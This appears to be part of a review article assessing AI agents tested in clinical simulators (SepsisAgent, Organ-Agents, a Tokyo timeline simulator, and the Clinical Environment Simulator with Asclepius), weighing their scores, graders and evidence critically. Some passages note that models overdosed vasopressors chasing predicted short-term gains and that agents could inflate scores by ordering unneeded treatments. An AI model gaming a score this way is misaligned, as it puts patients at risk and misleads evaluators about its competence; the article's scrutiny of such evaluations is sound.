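None of these methods involves observing what happens to a patient whom the agent treats. They also adjust only for what the records contain. If doctors gave the high dose to patients who looked worse in some unrecorded way, those patients' deaths lower the score of an agent that favours the high dose.

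The scores are in reward points, with 15 for survival and −15 for death. About 67% of the patients in the full dataset survived 90 days, which would give an average of about 5 if only survival and death counted. The doctors score 5.06 on DR and 5.27 on WIS. On this rough conversion, SepsisAgent's DR score of 10.01 would mean that 83% survive. That would halve deaths by changing only fluids and vasopressors, an effect so large that it gives reason to doubt the estimate.

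### Access to the simulator, then training

Wu and colleagues first tested three existing language models on the 725 stays. They tested each model alone, then with the simulator, then with the simulator and a short summary of sepsis guidelines. "Overdosing" in the table means giving a strong vasopressor dose to a patient whose mean blood pressure is already above 95 mmHg.

| Who chooses the treatment | DR | WIS | WPDIS | Follows guidelines | Overdosing |
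|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 94.8% | 0.19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.13 | 6.59 | 10.82 | 80.6% | 2.18% |
| with simulator | 7.61 | 6.69 | 9.03 | 84.1% | 2.87% |
| with simulator and guidelines | 7.31 | 5.21 | 17.09 | 94.0% | 1.60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 | 9.09 | 13.98 | 96.4% | 2.58% |
| with simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 11.33 | 93.6% | 2.60% |
| with simulator and guidelines | 4.49 | 7.78 | 12.24 | 95.2% | 1.16% |
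| o3 | 8.32 | 9.17 | 20.38 | 90.6% | 1.57% |
| with simulator | 8.78 | 9.98 | 20.17 | 92.1% | 1.72% |
| with simulator and guidelines | 9.46 | 10.27 | 22.95 | 96.9% | 0.24% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 78.0% | 2.13% |
| SepsisAgent (Qwen3-4B, trained) | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 98.0% | 0.14% |

Access to the simulator alone raised WIS and lowered WPDIS for all three models, so the two methods give opposite answers about whether the simulator helped. Overdosing also rose for all three, though barely for Gemini. Wu and colleagues explain that the models aimed for the quick rise in blood pressure that the simulator predicted and did not account for the later harm of overtreatment.

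Adding the guidelines brought overdosing below its original level for all three models. But no model received the guidelines without the simulator, so the guidelines alone may have caused the drop. With both, Gemini still scored lower on all three estimates than it had alone.

Working alone, each of the language models also scores higher than the doctors on DR and WIS. GPT-4.1-mini does so despite following the guidelines less often and overdosing eleven times as often. It is more likely that the estimates overstate its performance than that it treats sepsis better than intensive care specialists.

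Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to use the simulator. It learned to forecast death and the need for vasopressors, imitated about 1,000 worked examples of consulting the simulator, and finally treated simulated patients for rewards. In this last stage it received or lost 15 points for the outcome, lost 10 for breaking a guideline, and at each step received

r = −0.025 · (1 if the SOFA score is above zero and unchanged) − 0.125 · (change in SOFA) − 2 · tanh(change in lactate)

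The tanh function keeps the lactate term between -2 and 2 points. If SOFA rises by 2 and lactate by 1, the agent loses about 1.8 points.

After training, SepsisAgent has the best score in every column of the table. The abstract also claims that it beats all earlier systems on off-policy value, but WD3QNE, a reinforcement-learning system without a language model, has a WIS of 12.07. SepsisAgent's guideline score partly reflects a training reward for following guidelines. Its reduction in overdosing is more persuasive, because the training reward didn't include that measure. Four people trained in emergency medicine checked the failures in 241 stays and confirmed overdosing in 0.8% of stays with SepsisAgent and 7% to 10% with the other models using the simulator.

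Even without the simulator, the trained model forecast which patients would need vasopressors better than it had before training, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.71. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned how patients change. However, the forecast is for patients under usual care, and the model was trained on the same forecast in its first stage of training.

### Organ-Agents

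In Organ-Agents (August 2025), Chang and colleagues gave each of nine organ systems its own copy of Qwen3-8B, a language model. Each copy predicts its system's measurements half an hour ahead. Another component selects which other organs' measurements each copy receives, so the kidney model can use blood pressure. The training data came from MIMIC-IV and covered 7,134 patients with sepsis and 7,895 without it.

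For patients kept out of training, the median squared error stayed below 0.16 for every organ system. Errors grew gradually over the 12 simulated hours. To limit this growth, a further component estimates the error in low-confidence predictions and corrects for it. The published formulas don't make clear how this correction works. The component learns to estimate the squared error, which doesn't indicate whether a prediction was too high or too low, and the formulas add the estimate in one place and subtract it in another.

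Chang and colleagues also tested the simulator on 22,689 patients at two hospitals in Tianjin. Its errors for the heart, lungs and nervous system rose by 20% to 30%, a moderate increase given that the patients were in a different country. Fifteen critical care doctors rated the simulated courses 3.9 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for how consistent the organs were with one another.

Unlike the other developers, Chang and colleagues tested a change of treatment. Some patients had received fluids within an hour of their sepsis diagnosis, and others after three to six hours. The simulator predicted how each patient would have done with the other timing. The researchers then compared these simulated patients with real patients who had received fluids at that time, matching them by *propensity score*, the estimated chance that a patient with given characteristics would receive a treatment. The simulated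 and real patients' measurements differed only modestly, and their scores for severity of illness were close.

This is a better test than forecasting alone, but a simulator could pass it while getting the effect of fluids wrong. Matching balances only recorded characteristics, so confounding can remain. If timing makes little difference over 12 hours, a simulator that did not account for the fluids would also match the real patients. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues removed the treatment records from the models that predict each organ system, but not from the component that selects which other organs' measurements they receive. The error for the cardiovascular system rose only from 0.150 to 0.170, which suggests these models can forecast fairly well while making little direct use of the treatments.

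A randomised trial would provide a stricter check, because chance decides who receives which treatment. Researchers could simulate both arms of a completed trial and see whether the simulated difference between them matches the real one. The trial that Chang and colleagues plan will instead test whether doctors who use the simulator get better results.

### A simulator that also predicts the doctors

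In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on more than 200 million records from the University of Tokyo Hospital. It works like a language model, but predicts the next entry in a patient's timeline instead of the next word. An entry can be a diagnosis, a drug order, a laboratory result, a discharge or the passing of time. The simulator adds each prediction to the timeline, then uses the extended timeline to predict the next entry.

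The test used patients admitted in 2023, after the training data ended. Akagi and colleagues ran 256 simulations of up to seven days from each of 103,579 starting points, about 26.5 million in total. An event's predicted probability is the share of runs in which it occurs, so a transfusion in 64 of 256 runs has a predicted probability of 25%.

They checked eight events, including death, discharge, transfusions and low blood potassium. For each, about as many events occurred as were predicted, and patients given a higher risk were more likely to have the event. The simulated laboratory results had nearly the same distribution as the real ones, with slightly too many abnormal values. This is strong evidence of accurate forecasting over a week, though at a single hospital.

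The simulator would need changes before an agent could treat its patients. It doesn't simulate vital signs, so an agent couldn't ask for the pneumonia patient's oxygen saturation. It also writes the drug orders itself, because its timelines include doctors' actions as well as the course of the illness.

A researcher could insert an agent's order into the timeline and let the simulator continue. Akagi and colleagues suggest changing treatments this way as a future use, but they report no test of it and acknowledge that virtual drug trials may also require causal inference methods. For example, an agent might order an antibiotic for MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common drugs. In the records, that order usually came from a doctor who suspected a serious infection. The simulator might therefore predict a worse week for the patient because the order makes her look sicker, even if the antibiotic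 would have helped her.

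## An emergency department simulated with a language model

The Clinical Environment Simulator uses an off-the-shelf language model, GPT-4.1, to write the patients' changing findings. Hand-written rules track time, allocate beds and determine when an untreated patient begins to get worse. The agent works a whole shift in an emergency department, looking after several changing patients at once.

Luo and colleagues proposed the simulator in March 2026, in an article written partly in the conditional. A patient engine would simulate each illness and its response to treatment, and a hospital engine would track beds, staff and equipment. They wanted to test whether an agent's delays harm patients, whether a long workup for one patient uses up capacity that others need, and how the agent handles simultaneous emergencies or failed computer systems. The scores would cover how well the hospital runs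 as well as patient outcomes.

By June, NDTV's *Harvard, South Korean Researchers Launch World's First Virtual AI Hospital* and HLTH's *SNUH and Harvard Launch First Virtual Hospital for Medical AI Validation* (2026) were describing it as an existing platform. The version Yuan and colleagues used for their experiments is narrower than the proposal, since it simulates one emergency department and scores only the care of each patient. The lab's website at Harvard Medical School still lists a simulator of an entire hospital as a goal.

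A separate paper on the working platform is hard to find, and Yuan and colleagues give the fullest public account of its rules. Four of these five researchers also wrote the proposal, so largely the same people produced the simulator and its main results.

### One five-minute turn

A standard shift lasts six simulated hours, or 72 turns of five minutes. Twelve patients arrive at different times in a department with four beds and six nurses, and the agent is the only physician. In each turn, the simulator first brings in any patients who are due. It then moves waiting patients into free beds, processes pending orders and updates the vital signs. Orders the agent gives during a turn wait until the turn ends. The clock stops while the agent computes, so a slow model loses no simulated time.

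Suppose the pneumonia patient gets a bed on arrival and the agent sees her at once. A full history and examination takes ten minutes. The agent then orders oxygen and a chest X-ray, and the X-ray is back by minute 25. A nurse gives the antibiotics by minute 30, and they take effect between minutes 45 and 60. Her deterioration threshold is at minute 90 at the earliest, so the agent has at least half an hour to spare.

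Other patients use up that half hour. Twelve patients share four beds over six hours, which gives them an average of at most two hours each, but a PCR panel, which looks for the genetic material of many microbes, takes 125 minutes alone. Taking full histories from everyone would use two of the agent's six hours. If the agent calls a specialist, the specialist responds after 10 to 20 minutes, and the consultation takes another 10 to 60. The specialist has only the information the agent has and can't see the diagnosis on file.

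Severely ill patients, such as those in shock from blood loss, have thresholds between 30 and 60 minutes. An agent that takes a full history and then waits 45 minutes for clotting tests is at minute 55, as late as the agent in the earlier timing example that ordered its tests one at a time. For these patients, an agent has to start treatment before all the results are back.

Blood cultures take about 24 hours, so no result can come back during a shift. An agent in the simulator therefore can't see how giving antibiotics too early spoils a culture.

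### Before and after the threshold

The simulator divides patients into three classes. Patients with minor complaints never deteriorate. Moderately ill patients, including those with community-acquired pneumonia or with sepsis but no shock, have a threshold for deterioration between 90 and 120 minutes. Severely ill patients have a shorter threshold.

Until the threshold, a patient's vital signs fluctuate around their starting values. If the agent hasn't completed the critical actions by then, the patient declines through early, moderate and severe phases. Once the agent completes them, the decline stops and the vital signs recover at a rate suited to the treatments.

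Only a severely ill patient can have a "code blue", an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. A code blue occupies the agent for 20 to 30 minutes, sends the patient to intensive care and lowers the scores for that encounter. The pneumonia patient can't have one, no matter how long the agent neglects her.

The rules and the case file therefore set the main course of the illness. Each case file comes from the de-identified record of a real emergency visit and contains the first vital signs, the correct diagnosis, the critical actions, the acceptable dispositions and the threshold. GPT-4.1 supplies the details, writing the history and examination findings, the test results and the new vital signs at each turn. Yuan and colleagues mention limits on how far the vital signs may fluctuate, but don't explain how those limits combine with the numbers GPT-4.1 writes.

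Having rules set the direction of the illness helps, because a language model left to invent all of it might let one patient recover untreated and another collapse for no reason. But the resulting illness is rather artificial. A real patient who is bleeding heavily usually gets steadily worse from the start, while this one stays stable for at least half an hour. An agent that watches for early trends, as a good emergency doctor would, therefore has little to find before the threshold.

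### Right diagnosis, incomplete treatment

Yuan and colleagues ran each agent once on 120 patients, in ten batches of twelve. Three agents had only brief instructions: OpenAI's Codex (model version not stated), Google's Gemini (apparently Gemini 3, from November 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. They also built a stronger baseline by giving Claude Code 17 purpose-built tools and a hand-written operating manual. Their own system, Asclepius, adds further components to that baseline. GPT-4.1 graded every encounter from 1 to 5.

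| Agent | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Disposition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, brief instructions | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Codex, brief instructions | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 | 2.74 |
| Claude Code, brief instructions | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 | 3.52 |
| Baseline (Claude Code with tools and manual) | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 | 3.80 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 | 4.10 |

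All five agents scored higher on diagnosis than on critical actions and timeliness. Yuan and colleagues call this difference the *execution gap*. Of the patients the baseline diagnosed correctly, 19% received no treatment specific to their disease. One had advanced bladder cancer, with fever, a fast pulse and signs of infection in the urine. The baseline treated the cancer and the abnormal blood chemistry, then admitted the patient without giving an antibiotic.

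The opposite happened in the pneumonia case in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making*, where the agent usually stabilised the patient but often chose a different diagnosis from the one on file.

It is hard to say how bad a score of 2.94 is without physicians' scores to compare it with. A check of the grading used sessions in which physicians worked in the Clinical Environment Simulator, but their scores don't appear to be public. If experienced emergency doctors scored 3 on the same patients, the agents' low score would reflect the test more than the agents' ability.

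### What Asclepius changed

Asclepius keeps the same underlying model and changes what surrounds it. Between shifts, a separate agent reads the records of completed shifts and rewrites the operating manual. During a shift, the main agent can consult a library of treatment guidance with drugs, doses and checklists. It also has three subagents, each with its own context. One chooses the next patient, another makes the diagnosis, and the third looks for treatments that the main agent has missed.

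Asclepius scored 0.73 points (25%) higher than the baseline on critical actions and 0.45 points (13%) higher on timeliness. Scores for diagnosis and disposition barely changed. The improvement required a modest amount of extra computation, as Asclepius made about 20% more calls to the language model and took about 50% longer to run.

The agent that rewrote the manual had learned from six of the ten batches, so the other four are a fairer test. On those 48 patients, the score for critical actions rose by 0.63 points, or 22% (p = 0.024). Timeliness rose by 0.31 and the overall score by 0.19, but neither gain was statistically significant. The overall score had risen by 0.36 on the six batches used for rewriting.

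The rewritten manual seems to have contributed little to the gains that carried over to new patients. When the system already had the library and subagents, replacing the original manual with the rewritten one raised the overall score on the held-out batches by 0.02. The baseline with only subagents added scored 3.97 on those batches, the same as full Asclepius, although the full system did better on critical actions (3.54 against 3.35). Yuan and colleagues argue that decisive improvement requires all three components. Their counts of specific failures across all ten batches support this better than the held-out scores do.

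One of those counts is the number of patients who left the department after the agent had ordered at most one treatment. Their share rose from 16% in the first two hours of the shift to 57% in the last two for the baseline, and from 10% to 12% for Asclepius. Both systems received the same patients in the same order, so a harder mix of patients late in the shift can't explain the difference between them.

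The gap in timeliness between severe and non-severe patients was 1.13 points with the baseline and 0.23 with Asclepius. "Severe" here refers to the 20 patients whose care under the baseline the grader had rated worst overall, not to the simulator's own severity class. Some of those encounters will have gone badly by chance, so a second run of any agent would tend to do better on them. But adding any one component to the baseline also involved a second run, and the gap then stayed between 0.94 and 1.10. Chance therefore probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

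### The patient with atrial flutter

The atrial flutter encounter described near the start is an example of the execution gap. The baseline agent made the correct diagnosis but left the patient's heart racing.

In the Asclepius run, the treatment subagent found that the plan lacked a drug to control the heart rate and longer-term protection against clots. Before giving diltiazem, which slows the heart, the main agent ruled out low blood pressure, an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart and a type of heart failure, any of which can make the drug dangerous. It then started the anticoagulant apixaban to prevent a stroke and admitted the patient to cardiology.

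Scoring only the diagnosis would have left out the untreated heart rate, the patient's decline and the safety checks. A fixed case with a treatment checklist could have shown that a drug was missing, but it couldn't have tested whether the agent would notice the rising pulse and reconsider. It's unclear from the published account whether the baseline had decided where to send the patient before the decline began. If it hadn't, it had several turns to correct the mistake.

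An agent gets little credit for such a correction under the four scores. Critical actions count whenever the agent completes them, so a late rescue still earns those marks. But timeliness depends on finishing before the threshold, and an agent that recognises the decline, has the right diagnosis and calls a rapid response team may get only 2 out of 5. None of the scores measures how quickly the agent noticed or whether it worked out the cause.

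### Other explanations for the gap

Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to how current agents handle many patients over a long shift. This is plausible, but every agent they tested worked the same kind of shift, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of patients from other causes.

The growing share of barely treated patients fits their explanation, as does the benefit of subagents that each concentrate on one decision. But the baseline may also have rushed to clear the department before the shift ended, or the later patients may have needed more complicated treatment. A researcher could measure the effect of patient load by running each patient alone in the department.

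An agent can submit a diagnosis in its own words, but a treatment has to match one of 6,888 items in a catalogue. For the baseline and Asclepius, software matches the agent's wording to the catalogue using a list of abbreviations, a search by meaning and a check against the names on screen. An agent can therefore choose the right drug and still fail to order it. In one comparison, critical actions rose from 3.41 to 3.67 when the subagents placed orders themselves instead of passing written advice to the main agent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to orders that had failed to match the catalogue after the main agent reworded them. The increase is more than a third of Asclepius's total gain on critical actions, but each version was run only once.

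Some of the gap also comes from not knowing the expected treatment. The treatment library contains regimens and doses. The rewritten manual added 13 types of presentation and corrected an anticoagulant dose that was suitable for preventing clots but not for treating them. Choosing the right dose is clinical judgement, and a diagnosis score doesn't measure it. The unchanged diagnosis scores therefore can't confirm Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that their gains came from execution and not from clinical judgement.

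**The scoring.** The scales for diagnosis and treatment aren't equivalent. A defensible alternative diagnosis earns 4, and naming the right organ system without enough detail earns 3. The score for critical actions depends on the share of a list that the agent completes, and timeliness can't exceed 3 if anything on that list is missing. Suppose a patient needs six actions and the agent completes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all six in

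0.9⁶ = 53%

of encounters. Even if it never wastes a minute, the other 47% can score at most 3 for timeliness, so its average can't exceed about 4.1. Part of a low timeliness score is therefore a second penalty for incomplete treatment, and part of Asclepius's gain in timeliness follows from its gain in critical actions.

None of these causes depends on a patient's condition changing. The agents in ClinEnv handled one recorded admission at a time and never saw the effects of their own treatments, yet they too did much better at diagnosis than at management. The missing antibiotic for the patient with bladder cancer would have been just as clear in a test with a fixed record, provided someone checked for it.

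A comparison run with patients whose conditions don't change would separate these effects, but Yuan and colleagues don't report one. With little new software, researchers could put all twelve patients in the class that never deteriorates, stop treatments from altering the findings, and keep the arrivals, catalogue and answer key the same. The grader could still compare the time of each treatment with the original threshold. If the score for critical actions stayed near 2.94, the changing patients would explain little of the gap. The score might also fall, because a patient who is visibly getting worse can remind an agent to treat.

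### How physicians checked the simulator

Two checks by physicians support the simulator. Yuan and colleagues credit both to Luo and colleagues.

In the first, an internal medicine physician reviewed 2,802 items from 78 scenarios without seeing the case files or the instructions given to GPT-4.1. An automated checker had already judged whether each item was plausible, and the physician agreed with the checker on 92.5% of the items. Gwet's AC1, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

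Agreement with the checker isn't the same as plausibility. If both had rejected the same half of the items, they would have agreed perfectly about a very poor simulator. The two published figures do give an idea of how many items passed. AC1 is

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

so an agreement of 0.925 and an AC1 of 0.92 put chance agreement at about 0.06. For a choice between "plausible" and "implausible", AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the two raters put in one category. That makes p about 97%. The larger category was presumably "plausible", since the checker tended to err towards flagging too much.

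This is encouraging about GPT-4.1, whose individual outputs mostly looked reasonable to the physician, but less encouraging about the checker. Two raters who each passed 97% of items at random would agree on about 94% of them, slightly more than the checker and the physician did. Because the published figures are rounded, the pass rate could be as low as 94%. Random raters would then agree on 89% of items, and the checker would have done somewhat better than chance. The number of implausible items that both the checker and the physician caught would show whether it did.

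Individual items can be plausible even when the course of the illness is not. An oxygen saturation of 86% is believable in a patient with pneumonia, and so is 94%, but a change from one to the other in 20 minutes may not be realistic for the dose of oxygen given. For an agent that learns from the patient's response, a realistic change matters more than plausible individual readings. Developers of learned patient models compare the models' forecasts with what happened to real patients. Yuan and colleagues report no such comparison for GPT-4.1. Suitable data may exist, because the proposal cites MC-MED, a dataset of patient monitoring in an emergency department. Researchers could give the simulator a real patient's first readings and recorded treatments, then compare its output for the next few hours with the patient's record.

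Even a good match wouldn't show that the simulator correctly predicts the effects of a different treatment, for the same reasons that apply to models learned from records. *CliniCARE-Bench* notes that environments like this one simulate at least part of the patient's condition or its changes. Yuan and colleagues describe scores in the simulator as a proxy for clinical competence, not evidence of it.

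### How far to trust the scores

For the other check, a rater who didn't know the automated scores regraded 48 encounters from physicians' and agents' sessions. Agreement was 0.93 for diagnosis and 0.86 for both critical actions and timeliness, using a version of the same statistic that gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to apply the marking scheme much as a person would. None of the 48 encounters came from the Asclepius experiments, and the check doesn't establish that the marking scheme measures good care.

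GPT-4.1 both wrote the patients' findings and graded the encounters, so the same errors could affect both. If it wrongly treats a drug as working within minutes, it will write a quick recovery and then accept that recovery when it grades the encounter. Yuan and colleagues had four other models regrade the baseline and Asclepius runs.

| Judge | Gain in critical actions | Gain in timeliness |
|---|---|---|
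| GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

All the gains in the table are statistically significant. Gemini's grades are the most useful because Google's model is unrelated to the agent and the simulated patients. The regrading makes it very unlikely that the improvement came from how GPT-4.1 grades.

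Using five judges can't correct an error in the simulated patients, because all five read the same GPT-4.1 physiology and used the same answer keys. The published comparison also gives only the differences between Asclepius and the baseline. It confirms that Asclepius did better, but the measured size of the gap between diagnosis and treatment still depends on GPT-4.1's grades.

Each agent had only one run on each batch, and both the agent and the simulator behave partly at random. Asclepius's advantage in overall score ranged from −0.12 to 0.71 across batches. It was ahead on critical actions in all ten. If the two systems were equally good, that would happen about once in a thousand times, but six of the ten batches had influenced the manual. An equally good system would lead in all four of the others one time in 16. The statistical test on individual patients gives stronger evidence, though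 it doesn't measure how much the same agent's results would vary between runs on the same batch.

### Recovery by checklist

A patient's recovery in this simulator depends on the same list of critical actions that the grader uses. An agent that follows the list therefore gets both a good score and a recovering patient, so the two results aren't independent. When an untreated patient declines, this doesn't confirm that the missing treatment mattered, because the rules start a decline in any moderately or severely ill patient who passes the threshold with a critical action outstanding.

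The patient with atrial flutter may be an example. Under the rules, the missing action would have triggered a decline regardless of how much the racing heart and the fluids contributed to the falling oxygen. Suppose apixaban was also on the list, and an agent gave diltiazem without it. Under the rules as written, the patient would keep getting worse, even though apixaban prevents strokes over months and years and has no effect on the patient's heart rate that afternoon. GPT-4.1 might soften the decline when it writes the vital signs, but the published rules don't require it to.

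A sound alternative to the listed treatment raises a more serious problem. The grader accepts different names for the same drug and any dose within the normal range. The outcome is less clear if the list requires diltiazem but the agent restores the normal rhythm with an electric shock, which can also be appropriate for atrial flutter. The agent might lose marks, as it would on a fixed record, but here it might also be shown a heart rate that keeps rising after the shock. If it relies on that response, it will conclude that a good treatment has failed and try something else, perhaps something riskier.

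Agents can also raise their scores by ordering too much, because the list rewards critical actions and the published marking scheme has no general deduction for unnecessary treatment. Asclepius checks seven categories of treatment before a patient leaves, which is sensible when the usual fault is omission. But Yuan and colleagues don't report how many unneeded drugs it gave, so its higher scores could have come with some overtreatment.

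Developers could reduce the dependence on one plan by having several doctors write acceptable plans for each patient, then checking that the simulated patient recovers under each one. They could also run plans that doctors consider harmful and see whether the patient gets worse.
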